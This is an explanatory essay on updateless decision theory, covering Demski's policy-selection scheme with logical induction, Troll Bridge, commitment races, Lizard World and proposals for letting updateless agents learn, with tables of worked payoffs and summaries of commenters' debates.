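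The set of candidate programs has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best one, but it must grow slowly. Suppose 1,000 programs are each worth $50 and the early estimates are wrong by up to $20 in either direction. The highest estimate will probably be nearly $70. If the winners are regularly overvalued by $15, a trader can profit by betting against every program within $10 of the top, and its bets will lower the estimates. This correction works only if the trader has time to go through the whole list. Demski did not calculate how fast the list could safely grow, but he thought some rate would work.

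The early stage also partly answers a question Soares and Fallenstein left open, which is how an agent should reason about its algorithm returning something it does not in fact return. At stage f(n), the agent doesn't know which program it will select, so it can ask how well things go given that it selects p. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes this instead of searching for one correct theory of such "what if" questions. The answers differ from stage to stage, and Demski doesn't think any stage gives the correct ones, but he thinks some give answers with most of the properties people want.

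### When the agent can outthink its predictor

*Agent Simulates Predictor* is Newcomb's problem with an agent powerful enough to compute the predictor's forecast. The agent knows what is in box B before choosing, as in transparent Newcomb, so it takes both boxes. The predictor can't run the agent's whole calculation, but it can work out from general principles that such an agent will take both. It therefore leaves box B empty, and the agent's extra computing power costs it $999,000.

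*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* quotes the problem from Drescher and credits a formal model to Slepnev. In that model, one side has more computing power, while the other has axioms strong enough to prove that the first side's weaker system is sound. Each side can therefore use its own advantage to predict the other. Demski's version needs only the difference in computing power, because a logical inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. His agent runs its inductor to stage n, while the predictor has time only to reach an earlier stage, g(n).

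The scheme succeeds if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n). When the agent selects its program, it doesn't yet know the forecast, but the predictor has time to repeat the selection and see the result. The agent therefore expects $1,000,000 if it selects a program that takes only box B and $1,000 if it selects one that takes both. It selects the first, which still takes only box B after the agent has calculated that the money is there. If f(n) were larger than g(n), the agent could already know the forecast when it selected a program, and it would take both boxes.

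The best program depends on the predictor's rule for filling box B. If the predictor fills it whenever it thinks the agent is at least 95% likely to leave box A, a program that leaves box A 96% of the time averages $1,000,040, which is $40 more than one that always leaves it. If the predictor instead fills box B in proportion to its confidence that the agent will leave box A, each extra percentage point of leaving box A gains $10,000 from box B and loses $10 from box A, so the best program always leaves box A.

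This is one of Demski's all-upside cases, and an early choice looks clearly right. But he also gives a case in which no choice may be early enough. A maker designs an agent to plant flowers, gives it an arbitrary utility function, and runs it only if the maker can predict from its code that it will plant them. Planting lowers the agent's utility, but the agent still does better than if it never existed. An agent that knows it exists has no reason to plant. Under the policy-selection scheme, the agent will select a planting program if it chooses before it can infer that it exists. But if its axioms or first sensory data already imply that it exists, a slower-growing f doesn't help.

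### Betting on a mathematical fact

In counterfactual mugging on a mathematical fact, the scheme pays if the market can't yet compute the fact at stage f(n). The table shows what happens in problem 2,000,000 with three choices of f. It assumes that the agent understands the bet when it selects its program and knows nothing about a digit until it has finished calculating it.

| f(n) | Stages before selecting | Digit that takes 500 stages | Digit that takes 5,000 stages |
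|---|---|---|---|
| log₂ n | 20 | Pays | Pays |
| √n | 1,414 | Refuses | Pays |
| n/2 | 1,000,000 | Refuses | Refuses |

An agent that wants to pay on easier digits can use a slower-growing f, but then it selects its program with less reliable beliefs. Demski considers this a real trade-off, because an agent that is still ignorant of easy facts has to take "crazier possibilities" seriously. f(n) also keeps growing, so the agent will eventually refuse to pay on any given digit. If f is the base-2 logarithm, the agent can compute the 500-stage digit before selecting its program once n reaches 2⁵⁰⁰.

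Most mathematical facts become known gradually. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski imagines that Omega bets on whether a large number is prime, and asks how many rules of thumb about primes the agent should use before it decides. Suppose the number is near 10¹⁰⁰ and is not prime, and Omega would have given the prize if the number had been prime. With Omega's usual payment and prize, paying is the better policy if the prize had a probability above about 0.99%.

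| What the agent has worked out | Probability that the number is prime | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Only its size | 0.43% | −$56 |
| It is odd | 0.87% | −$12 |
| It is also not divisible by 3 | 1.30% | $32 |
| It is also not divisible by 5 | 1.63% | $64 |
| It is not prime | 0% | −$100 |

The agent refuses if it has worked out almost nothing, pays if it has done a little arithmetic, and refuses again if it has finished the calculation. The second refusal is the familiar updateful one. But the table gives no reason to prefer the agent's judgement after testing for 3 to its judgement before the test.

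Slepnev, commenting on the same post, analysed a bet of this kind using proofs instead of probabilities. His agent can find only short proofs. Omega can find medium-length proofs, which are enough to simulate the agent. Only a long proof can settle the statement that serves as the coin. If the statement is true, an agent that pays loses $100. If it is false, Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it can prove "if the statement is true, the agent pays". The agent looks for short proofs of what each choice would yield in each case, adds the two payoffs, and takes the choice with the highest provable total.

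The agent easily proves that paying brings a total of $9,900. If it refused because it found a proof that refusing brings more, there would be a medium-length proof that it refuses. A refuser gets the prize only if Omega can also prove that if the statement is true, the agent pays. Together, the two proofs would show that the statement is false, which no medium-length proof can do. So the agent pays.

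Slepnev then pointed out a flaw in this result. He knew that the statement was hard to settle, but the agent didn't. As far as the agent can prove, there may be a medium-length proof that the statement is false. "If the statement is true, the agent pays" would then be trivially provable of every agent, and Omega would reward those that refuse too. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that no medium-length proof reaches a contradiction, which it can't do using only short proofs. It therefore pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. Slepnev concluded that an agent too weak to settle the statement is also too weak to prove that it is hard to settle, and he doubted that switching to logical induction would help.

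Demski replied that the agent doesn't need a proof. It can guess that a statement is hard from experience or from the assumptions that cryptographers rely on. If it has no basis for a guess, it should allow that Omega might find the answer easily. This seems a good answer, and Slepnev accepted that it might work. Slepnev also suggested that the agent could then spend a small fixed time choosing a successor program and run it. The successor would compute the answer if it was betting on the statement and pay if it faced Omega's mugging. Demski answered that a program chosen after so little thought could be terrible.

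### Why nothing fixes f

Demski called the scheme "a dirty trick" when he introduced it, and later a messy compromise. The agent should wait until its beliefs are sensible but choose before it learns the decisive fact, and the theory has no rule for when that is. There may be no such moment. If the agent needs 1,000 stages to understand the bet and 500 to compute the digit, every choice of f is too early or too late. Even if each problem has a suitable moment, the stage can differ between problems, and the agent uses one f for all of them.

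An agent that chooses early can reduce the danger by selecting a program that thinks for longer before settling anything important. This works only if the agent's early beliefs reflect how unreliable they are, though they don't have to be accurate. Logical induction doesn't guarantee even this when it has run for only a short time.

Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs would be too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging. Armstrong also suggested committing in advance to ignore the result of the coin. Demski accepted this as a rule for one special case, but he didn't think information divides neatly into what an agent should ignore and what it should use. The more general question is how the agent's action should depend on each thing it learns.

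The researcher Richard Ngo proposed using an even earlier stage to decide when the agent should fix its policy. The agent would run its inductor to stage f(f(n)) and use its beliefs there to decide how to use its beliefs at stage f(n). It would then use the stage-f(n) beliefs to select the program that acts at stage n. In problem 2,000,000, with f as the base-2 logarithm, it would make the first decision after four stages.

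Demski preferred to rely on human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about, because mistakes in either direction could be serious. An artificial intelligence that is too updateless might hand over control to beings that we don't think exist, because they were plausible under its early beliefs. One that is too updateful might miss chances to cooperate across many possible worlds. Martín Soto, who had tried extra stages in his work with Demski, said that they only move the problem. Each added stage gives more protection against learning the wrong thing, but it leaves the first decision to even sillier beliefs. To know exactly which facts to leave out, an agent must either have already thought about them or have started with a lucky prior. Soto agreed that people should look for a method that suits the world we live in, because he thought no general solution was possible.

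### Troll Bridge

So far, a slower-growing f has allowed the agent to handle more cases, but in Troll Bridge it only delays the failure. An agent can cross a bridge or stay where it is. Staying is worth 5, and crossing safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and crossing is worth 0. An agent that has no other reason to stay should cross whenever it isn't exploring.

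Demski gives a proof sketch, based on ideas from Sam Eisenstat, that an agent using the scheme will stop crossing. It uses *Löb's theorem*, by which a formal system of the usual kind that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X. Let X be the claim that crossing leads to an explosion. If the agent's early inductor had a proof of X, the agent would select a program that stays. It would then cross only when exploring, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if X is provable, X is true. The agent can follow this argument, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X. From then on it crosses only when exploring, and each explosion seems to confirm its belief. Any f that keeps growing will eventually reach a stage where the proof is available.

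Demski's later write-up, *Troll Bridge*, covers other kinds of agent. One that uses logical induction to choose its actions directly can cross safely for a long time, apparently learning that the bridge is sound, and then find the proof and stop. Another assigns probabilities to everything but respects proofs. It won't cross even if an explosion would leave it only a millionth of a unit worse off, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion and so never weighs the small risk against the reward.

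Christiano doubted the argument. He suggested checking what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's wealth tried to make the agent cross. Demski thought the trader would lose its money as soon as the theorem prover proved that crossing was bad, at least in a version of the inductor that becomes certain of whatever it proves. He agreed that somebody should check the other versions.

One reader of the later post thought that the simplest agent, which acts only on proofs, was reasoning sensibly. In that version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and hence that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so the agent should not cross. Demski wasn't convinced, and compared the agent to a chess player. A player judging a move has to work out what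 would follow from it. If she assumes that only a lunatic would make the move, and that a lunatic would play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move just because she never makes it.

As the comparison shows, the proof is odd in that the agent's claim about the bridge is true of its own behaviour only because it never crosses except when exploring. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggested that if beliefs about what would happen are partly a matter of judgement, the agent can prove that crossing implies disaster and still expect a good result from crossing. The argument then fails because a proof of disaster no longer makes the agent stay. This requires the agent to keep its expectations about actions separate from what it can prove about them, which the 2017 scheme doesn't do.

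### Learning or committing

In 2024, Soto argued that an agent faces the same trade-off with every piece of information it might acquire. An agent that lets its actions depend on the trillionth digit of pi can use the digit to do better mathematics, win a quiz, or pursue goals it can't yet foresee. But its possible selves in the odd and even cases may then act against each other, and it loses the $4,950 that Omega's bet was worth. If it knew the digit would matter only in a quiz, it could commit to using the digit only there. But usually an agent doesn't know in advance where a fact will help or hurt, and it may not even have thought of the fact.

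Soto argued that if the agent learned everything before deciding which facts to use, that decision would itself depend on what it had learned. Once it knows the digit is odd, it will decide to use that fact and refuse to pay. If the rule for deciding is instead fixed in advance, the agent is back to choosing a policy early.

Yudkowsky objected to the idea that updateless agents are afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed, and said he had called updateless agents "scared" only to make the idea vivid. Demski's scheme supports Yudkowsky, since the selected program sees all the later prices. But the agent must still decide in advance how its actions will depend on those prices, and it can decide badly. Soto's trade-off therefore still applies to how the agent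 uses information, but it gives no reason to avoid learning.

Another commenter proposed that an agent update on everything it calculates but not on what it observes. An agent following this rule could always calculate as much as it liked, and would still pay in Nesov's version with a coin. It would refuse to pay if the bet depended on a digit of pi, which the commenter accepted because such bets seem rare. The agent could also bind itself in advance if it saw one coming.

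This rule makes the agent give up more than the doubtful gamble in the commenter's example. It also does worse in Agent Simulates Predictor, where committing early has no downside. There the agent calculates the forecast, so an agent that updates on every calculation takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Soto's own objections were that observation and calculation have no sharp boundary between them, and that other agents might not give up the advantage of committing early. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski had already written that he thought it still made sense to be updateless about observations but not about logical uncertainty, though he was uncomfortable treating them so differently.

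### Racing to choose first

Other agents can make thinking longer a disadvantage even when no one is betting on a mathematical fact. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts a game that Slepnev described in 2011. A human and an agent that can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the amount they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. If the agent simulates her and then chooses its best reply, a human who understands this can write 9, and the agent will write 1. If the agent had settled on writing 5 whatever she wrote, and she knew this, her best reply would have been 5.

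The game of *Chicken* makes the danger on the other side clearer. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight on. One driver's payoffs might be:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0 | −10 |
| Go straight | 10 | −100 |

In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees her do it and can still swerve. An updateless driver can win without doing this, by adopting a policy of going straight whatever she learns about her opponent. An updateful opponent who understands this policy will swerve.

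Now suppose both drivers are updateless and choose before working out much about each other. A driver who is more than 90% sure the other will swerve has a higher expected payoff from going straight. If each is 95% sure, each expects 4.5 from going straight and −0.5 from swerving, so both go straight, crash, and get −100 each. A little more thought might have shown each driver that the other reasoned the same way, but each had a reason to choose before finding out.

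An updateless agent wants to settle its policy before others settle theirs, so that they have to respond to it. Demski described this in 2019 as "a race to make the most uninformed decision". The race leaves the agent less time for the harder task of choosing a whole policy. He compares the result to two people writing down their decisions at the same moment without seeing each other's, which is a poor way to coordinate. Agents that don't insist on choosing first can at least use past experience to predict each other. His 2017 scheme is open to the same problem, and he expected the outcome of games between agents using it to change greatly if they used different functions f.

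Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar argument two months later in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He argues that who commits "first" depends on what each agent has learned about the others when it commits, and that clock time matters only indirectly. He imagines two artificial agents that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of a fair division differ slightly, so when they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully and they go to war. He considers the objection that intelligent agents would see this coming, and replies that they would all gain by thinking for longer, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. He mentions that when he first learned about updatelessness he resolved to be updateless from then on, and that he is now glad he couldn't bind himself.

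Some commenters thought that better policies would remove the incentive to race. One suggested that an agent facing a driver committed to going straight should sometimes go straight too, just often enough to make the commitment a mistake. With the payoffs in the table above, a 10% chance is enough. The committed driver then averages −1, which is worse than the 0 she would get if both swerved. The other driver averages −19, compared with −10 for always swerving. This policy deters an opponent only if she works out the response before committing. Soto added that an opponent might have a policy of punishing this kind of resistance.

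A commenter on Demski's 2019 post made the bolder claim that nobody can exploit an agent by letting it think for longer. He argued that if a clever opponent turns himself into a madman who never swerves, the agent can crash into him, and the opponent, foreseeing this, won't become a madman. Dai asked what the commenter would do against such an agent if it had far more computing power and could simulate him. Dai himself would drive straight, because the agent would find this in its simulation and conclude that it should swerve. To resist, the agent would have to avoid treating Dai's decision as fixed even after proving what it was, and nobody knows how to build an agent that does this in general. The commenter then conceded that his agent would swerve if he drove straight at it.

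A comment on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026) suggests that early policy selection leaves out the updating some agents need before they can coordinate. The post is about exchanges between parties that cannot communicate and must rely on what they can infer about each other, and it doesn't discuss when to fix a policy. According to the comment, policy selection works well for selves or agents that are already coordinated, but agents that have never considered each other must first let some shared calculation, such as a contract, influence what they do, which involves a kind of updating. Demski likewise doubts that agents can settle on a good joint outcome without some form of learning.

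Other work aims to reduce the harm from this race rather than stop it. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published in April 2026 by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, describes results by DiGiovanni and colleagues from 2024. These results give conditions under which agents with incompatible demands would each choose an arrangement that leaves none of them worse off than if they had given in completely. In the game of Chicken above, two drivers committed to going straight would then get at least −10 each instead of −100. The agenda is cautious about the assumptions behind this result. It also leaves open whether such arrangements are harder to encourage when one agent moves first, in which case an agent that waits too long before committing to one may lose the chance.

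## Can an agent that has fixed its policy still learn?

An updateless agent learns in one sense, since its policy can prescribe different actions after different observations. But the weights it gave to possible worlds when it chose the policy never change, even for worlds it now knows are not real.

An agent with fixed weights usually makes the same choices as one that revises them. The fixed weights matter when the agent's current actions still affect payoffs in a world its observations have ruled out, especially if that effect never ends.

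### Paying every week for one toss

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) describes a case in which Omega collects repeatedly on a single coin toss. If the coin landed tails, Omega asks the agent for $100 every week forever. If it had landed heads, Omega would have simulated the tails case and given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the simulated agent paid. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments and values every dollar equally, except that it discounts later weeks so that the totals stay finite.

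Under the prior, each payment is worth $4,950 before discounting, whether it comes in the first week or the thousandth. Suppose the agent values each week's money at 99.9% of the previous week's. Paying forever is then worth $4,950,000, while paying for one year and stopping is worth about $251,000, so an updateless agent never stops. The choice between paying forever and refusing forever is the original problem with larger sums.

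Repetition made the bet safer when each week had its own coin toss, because a long run of tosses almost always includes some heads. When a single toss decides every week, the chance of ending up worse off stays at 50% however many weeks pass, and the loss grows. By the hundredth week, the self who saw tails has paid $10,000. Demski suspects that many people who would pay once would feel foolish by then. For anyone who wouldn't feel foolish, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi and has Omega bet on the same digit every week.

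One reader would pay every time for the coin but leaned towards never paying for the digit, because a world with a different digit would conflict with other things we know. Another pointed out that Omega could appear once and ask for a recurring payment. This seems right, and it suggests that the weekly visits change how the bet feels more than they change the bet itself. Demski conceded that the example appeals mainly to people who already share his intuition, and thought his next example would work better.

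### Lizard World

Decision theorists usually give the agent a prior that matches the story, with a fair coin, an honest Omega and nothing else. Demski asks how a real agent could come to have such a prior. More plausibly, the agent has gathered enough evidence over its life to be confident that it faces this bet. That is enough for an updateful agent, but an updateless agent also needs a prior that contains no other world where the payoff depends on how it answers Omega.

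Demski doubts this further condition would hold. Suppose the agent's prior gave a 50% chance to ending up on Earth and 50% to ending up in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward any visitor whose policy is to act updatefully everywhere else. The agent ends up on Earth, where Omega asks it for $100.

Let R be the lizards' reward, and suppose that Earth offers one mugging with a fair coin. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on Earth and nothing in Lizard World. A policy of refusing is worth nothing on Earth and R in Lizard World. With equal weights, the agent refuses if R is more than $4,950. If Lizard World has weight L, the agent refuses if

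L · R > (1 − L) · 4,950

| Weight of Lizard World in the prior | Reward above which the agent refuses on Earth |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 10% | $44,550 |
| 1% | $490,050 |
| 0.1% | $4,945,050 |

A large enough reward in an improbable world can therefore determine what the agent does on Earth. This holds even if the agent is certain that it is on Earth and will never meet a lizard, because the calculation uses neither fact.

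No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega, creates a similar conflict, but Demski uses the lizards to make a point about learning. An agent that starts out ignorant needs a broad prior, because evidence can't raise a probability that starts at zero. His example is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every world that a computer program could generate. A prior that broad also includes many strange worlds whose rewards depend on what the agent does in this one. Its breadth would let an updateful agent discover which world it is in, but can leave an updateless agent serving creatures it knows it will never meet.

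One commenter replied that the lizards matter only if they outweigh the anti-lizards, who punish what the lizards reward. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he didn't expect everything to cancel out. He still thought other possibilities would often influence an agent more than what it knows about its own situation, if its prior was broad and hadn't been designed with this danger in mind.

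Another commenter asked why the problem was special to UDT, since an ordinary Bayesian might believe that a god rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski answered that an updateless agent faces both problems, and that the lizards are harder to deal with. The god might exist in the world the Bayesian lives in, so she can look for evidence against him. The agent on Earth already has conclusive evidence that it isn't in Lizard World, but still refuses to pay.

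Slepnev doubted that updateless agents have any general difficulty with learning. He imagined two envelopes, one that holds $100 and another that costs $10,000 to open. A long calculation reveals which is which. An updateless agent does the calculation if it has time and otherwise leaves both envelopes shut. Demski adapted the example to values. An artificial intelligence considers it equally likely that puppies or rainbows are what matters, and it will find out which. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter. The best policy is to find out which matters and then make that, so the agent learns, as Slepnev expected.

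Demski then supposed that the two value systems are "nosy neighbors", which care about what happens in both possible worlds. If rainbows matter, they now matter equally in the world where the agent finds evidence for puppies, and puppies likewise. The expected values become:

| Policy | Each value system counts only its own world | Each counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Make what the evidence favours | 95 | 95 |
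| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make the opposite of what the evidence favours | 0 | 95 |

The agent now makes rainbows whatever it discovers, because rainbows are easier to produce and it cares about both worlds. Slepnev wondered whether such values make sense. Demski thought they could, since someone might care about the result of a mathematical calculation, and some calculations accurately model other worlds. He added that his complaint didn't depend on this, because it was that broad priors are full of nonsense that an agent can't easily remove without learning.

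### Two conditions for learning

Demski proposes two ways to define learning for an updateless agent. Let P₀ be the agent's prior, and let Pₙ be what that prior would become if the agent updated on everything it had observed by week n.

*Eventual Learning* requires the agent at time t to select its policy using P_f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. It resembles Demski's scheme for logical uncertainty, except that f controls how much experience the agent takes into account. If t is measured in weeks and f(t) is a tenth of t, rounded down, the agent acts on its original prior for nine weeks. In the tenth week, it starts to use what it had learned by the end of the first.

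*Learning-UDT* requires that for every n there is a time after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pₙ. This includes the original prior, P₀, so an agent can meet the requirement only if the same actions eventually maximise expected utility under P₀ and each updated prior.

With one coin, they never do. P₀ always favours paying, while P₁, which includes the news that the coin landed tails, always favours refusing. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, P₀ and P₁ both favour paying in week 50, because neither includes the result of that week's toss. The conditions therefore give these results:

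| Method | One coin for ever | A new coin each week |
|---|---|---|
| UDT with the original prior | Pays every week | Pays every week |
| Eventual Learning, f(t) = t/10 rounded down | Pays for nine weeks, then refuses | Pays every week |
| Eventual Learning, f(t) = t | Always refuses | Always refuses |
| Learning-UDT | No behaviour satisfies it | Pays every week after some point |

The second row shows the behaviour Demski wants. The agent gains from new coins but not from old ones. It also escapes the lizards, because it eventually selects its policy using a prior that includes the information that it is on Earth.

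The third row shows that an agent loses the benefit if it learns too fast, because an agent that uses everything it knows is updateful. Demski says in a footnote that such an agent would also satisfy Learning-UDT. That doesn't seem to follow from his stated definition, because an agent that refuses every new mugging goes against P₀ every week.

Learning-UDT is better understood as a restriction on priors. It can be satisfied if the lizards look only at the agent's first 100 muggings on Earth, each with its own coin, and offer enough to make refusing worthwhile, because the original prior then recommends refusing 100 times and paying from then on. It can't be satisfied if the lizards look at every mugging forever. Demski describes the restriction as a limit on how far one branch may remain entangled with another. He compares it to the assumption, common in theories of learning, that the world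 contains no deadly traps. Theories of learning assume this because an agent that might die at any step can't safely explore, though nobody believes it of the real world.

It is an open problem whether a prior can be broad enough to learn from and still meet this restriction. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn, but he does not claim that rationality requires Eventual Learning. He also considers letting the hypotheses in the prior bargain over their weights.

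### Which prior does the agent endorse?

Demski tests his case in a dialogue with an imagined Bayesian critic. The critic points out that an updateless agent departs from the best play in its own branch only for a good reason, which is a larger gain elsewhere. Eventual Learning requires the agent to ignore that reason. It also makes the agent want to change itself. In the one-coin case, an agent that will stop paying in the tenth week expects, by its original prior, to lose $4,950 in each week after that, so it would pay for a lock that forced it to continue. The critic also rejects the other remedy, limiting entanglement in the prior, because a prior that excludes worlds like the lizards' is a delusion if reality contains them.

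In 2024, Demski could answer that nobody had proved that UDT itself avoids self-modification. He and his colleagues have since sketched such proofs, under strong assumptions. His other reply doesn't depend on the lack of a proof. Updateless choice is at least as good as updateful choice if one trusts the prior, but an ignorant agent's prior deserves little trust, so a reason that comes from it is not automatically a good one.

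The critic objects that an agent must trust its own prior, because that is its best description of the world. He cites a result by the philosopher Ben Levinstein, according to which an agent that evaluates possible beliefs by how well they would guide its decisions will tend to rate its own the highest. Demski replies that this holds only for alternatives the agent can write down in full. Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are. If P_A and P_B are Alice's and Bob's probabilities, she defers to him if

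P_A(X | P_B(X) = y) = y

On learning that Bob gives X a probability of 70%, she will also give it 70%.

The critic accepts this, but says that Alice doesn't need to change her prior, since she can treat Bob's opinion as one more observation in her policy. Demski answers that she would first have to plan for every opinion Bob might have, and if his beliefs are as complex as hers, she may not be able to represent them. The critic concludes that UDT is an ideal that needs too much calculation, and that updating approximates it with less, but Demski wants to question the ideal itself.

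He asks the critic to imagine that people have discovered the correct human utility function and can build a machine that runs UDT with it. They only have to choose its prior. The critic wants it to have exactly the human prior. With a broader one, the machine would sacrifice human interests to worlds we don't believe in, and with a better informed one, it might reject bargains that we would endorse. But nobody knows exactly what the human prior is. Suppose there are two candidates, that the machine can work out which is right, and that giving each a fixed weight of 50% would end in catastrophe. The critic agrees that the machine should then update on which is right.

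Demski replies that people, like the machine, are still finding out which prior they want to use, so they should not yet be updateless about that question. He prefers to describe this as uncertainty about which beliefs one endorses, rather than about which beliefs one has. He must therefore accept that some priors are better than others in a way that accuracy doesn't capture. For example, the most accurate belief about a coin that landed tails is that it landed tails, yet we want a prior that gives heads and tails equal chances. He suggests that a coin counts as fair if the agent can see its flip as part of a long sequence with about half heads and no other pattern the agent can exploit.

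The argument gives an agent a reason to revise a prior it has come to reject, but not a reason to stop paying for the one coin. The agent can be sure that the coin was fair and that one half was the right prior, and still face Omega every week. One commenter also doubted that updating on which beliefs one endorses is any safer than other updating, since some Omega could punish that too. This is the trade-off Soto described. Demski was content to assume that nobody punishes such updating, provided the resulting theory behaves sensibly if somebody does.

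### Discovering a new possibility

A more limited proposal lets the agent revise its prior when it thinks of something that the prior left out. Macé, Clifton and SMK (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call such a discovery *awareness growth*. An example is a player who learns halfway through a board game of a rule she had never considered, as opposed to one she had considered unlikely.

Ordinary updating can't deal with such discoveries. If an agent has divided all its probability between X and Y, Z has none, and no observation can give it any. The agent has to construct a new prior that includes Z. One popular rule, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the old ratios. If X and Y had 60% and 40%, and Z now gets 20%, X and Y fall to 48% and 32%. Macé and colleagues report objections to making this a general rule, because a discovery can also affect how likely X is relative to Y.

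A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* one asks what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now. It then follows the policy that is best under this revised prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. It still doesn't update on its observations in the usual way.

Their example is a game of Chicken in which the other driver predicts Alice's policy perfectly and then moves first. Alice assumes that he will choose his best reply, so she plans to go straight whatever he does. She expects him to swerve, which would give her 10 under the payoffs given earlier. Instead, he goes straight, and she considers for the first time that he might be crazy, meaning that he goes straight whatever she does.

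Let p be the probability she should have assigned at the start to the other driver being crazy. If she always goes straight, she gets 10 against a normal driver and −100 against a crazy one. If her policy is to swerve when he goes straight, she gets −10 against either, because a normal driver will take advantage of her policy by going straight. Always going straight is better if p is less than 2/11, or about 18%.

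| p | Always go straight | Swerve if he goes straight | Open-minded Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | −10 | Goes straight |
| 50% | −45 | −10 | Swerves |

The first row shows how awareness differs from evidence. If Alice's policy is to go straight regardless, a normal driver would swerve, so a driver who keeps coming towards her must be crazy. An updateful Alice would draw that conclusion, swerve and lose 10. The open-minded Alice only becomes aware from his move that a driver might be crazy. She leaves the weight of that possibility at 10%, goes straight and crashes.

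In the second row, a normal driver can exploit Alice. If he knows that seeing him go straight will give her the idea and make her swerve, he will go straight, and she will get −10 instead of 10. Macé and colleagues also define a version that keeps its old plan whenever revising it would allow such exploitation. They prove that an agent can't in general both avoid exploitation and follow the best policy under its revised prior. They choose the best policy, on the grounds that Alice would have planned to swerve anyway if she had been fully aware from the beginning.

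Kokotajlo replied that this brings back the race to commit. An agent could threaten Alice in a way she had never imagined, and she would revise her prior to include the threat and give in. The response was that others gain only by making her aware of things she would have wanted to know at the start. That defence depends on how much weight an agent gives a newly imagined possibility. The normal driver's trick fails if that weight is 10% and works if it is 50%. Macé and colleagues leave the principles for setting those weights to further work.

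Open-mindedness of this kind doesn't stop the agent from paying in the weekly muggings, because the agent knew from the beginning that the coin could land tails, so tails is ordinary evidence. Nor does it remove Lizard World, since the agent was already aware of the lizards. One of the originators later explained that reflection on how to set priors was also meant to count as a reason for revising them. An agent that came to think 50% was an absurd weight for Lizard World could then reduce it, which is close to Demski's proposal.

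### Learning from repeated problems

adamShimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, credits Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel with a mathematical framework, infra-Bayesianism, that approaches the question from the theory of learning. It is meant for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong in detail. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent chooses the policy with the best guaranteed result, which is its expected utility under the least favourable distribution in the set.

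Kosoy and Appel replace ordinary updating with a rule that also keeps track of what the agent's policy earns in the branches it is no longer in. They prove that an agent using this rule ranks its remaining options exactly as it would have ranked them at the start, so it can update without wanting to abandon its plan. But the rule requires the agent to know what it would have done in every other branch, and they acknowledge that real agents don't know this.

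To represent a predictor, they include one distribution for each policy that the predictor might expect. If the agent then does something that contradicts the prediction, they score the result as extremely good, in the original version as an infinite reward. The least favourable case will therefore not include a false prediction that the agent has a good chance of exposing. In a later version, the contradictory branch drops out of the calculation of losses, which amounts to giving it the best possible score. With the best score set at $10,000, counterfactual mugging looks like this:

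| The agent's policy | Omega expects payment | Omega expects refusal | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,950 | $5,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

If the agent's policy is to pay but Omega predicts that it will refuse, the agent gets nothing after heads. After tails, it pays and contradicts the prediction, an outcome valued at $10,000. The average is $5,000, so the false prediction isn't the worst case for paying. Paying has a better worst case than refusing, so the agent pays.

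The method works here because a payer whom Omega has misjudged still has a 50% chance of being asked. *Pseudocausality* requires roughly this. If the predictor is wrong about an agent, the agent must have some chance of reaching a situation where it can prove the error. Newcomb's problem with an opaque box B meets the condition because the agent always gets to choose. XOR blackmail also meets it, because a homeowner whom the blackmailer wrongly expects to pay gets a letter when her house is sound, and she can refuse.

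Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor doesn't meet it. Suppose the agent would leave box A behind if it saw both boxes full, but the predictor expects it to take both. Box B is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and never gets to contradict the prediction. The agent is guaranteed $1,000, the same as an agent that would take both boxes, so the method gives no reason to prefer either policy.

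If the predictor sometimes fills box B by mistake, the agent has a chance to expose a false prediction. If the chance of a mistake is 1%, one round may not be enough, but in repeated play a contradiction gives the agent the best score in all later rounds too. A prediction that the agent will take both boxes in each of 1,000 rounds has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of never being contradicted, so false predictions can't determine the worst case for long.

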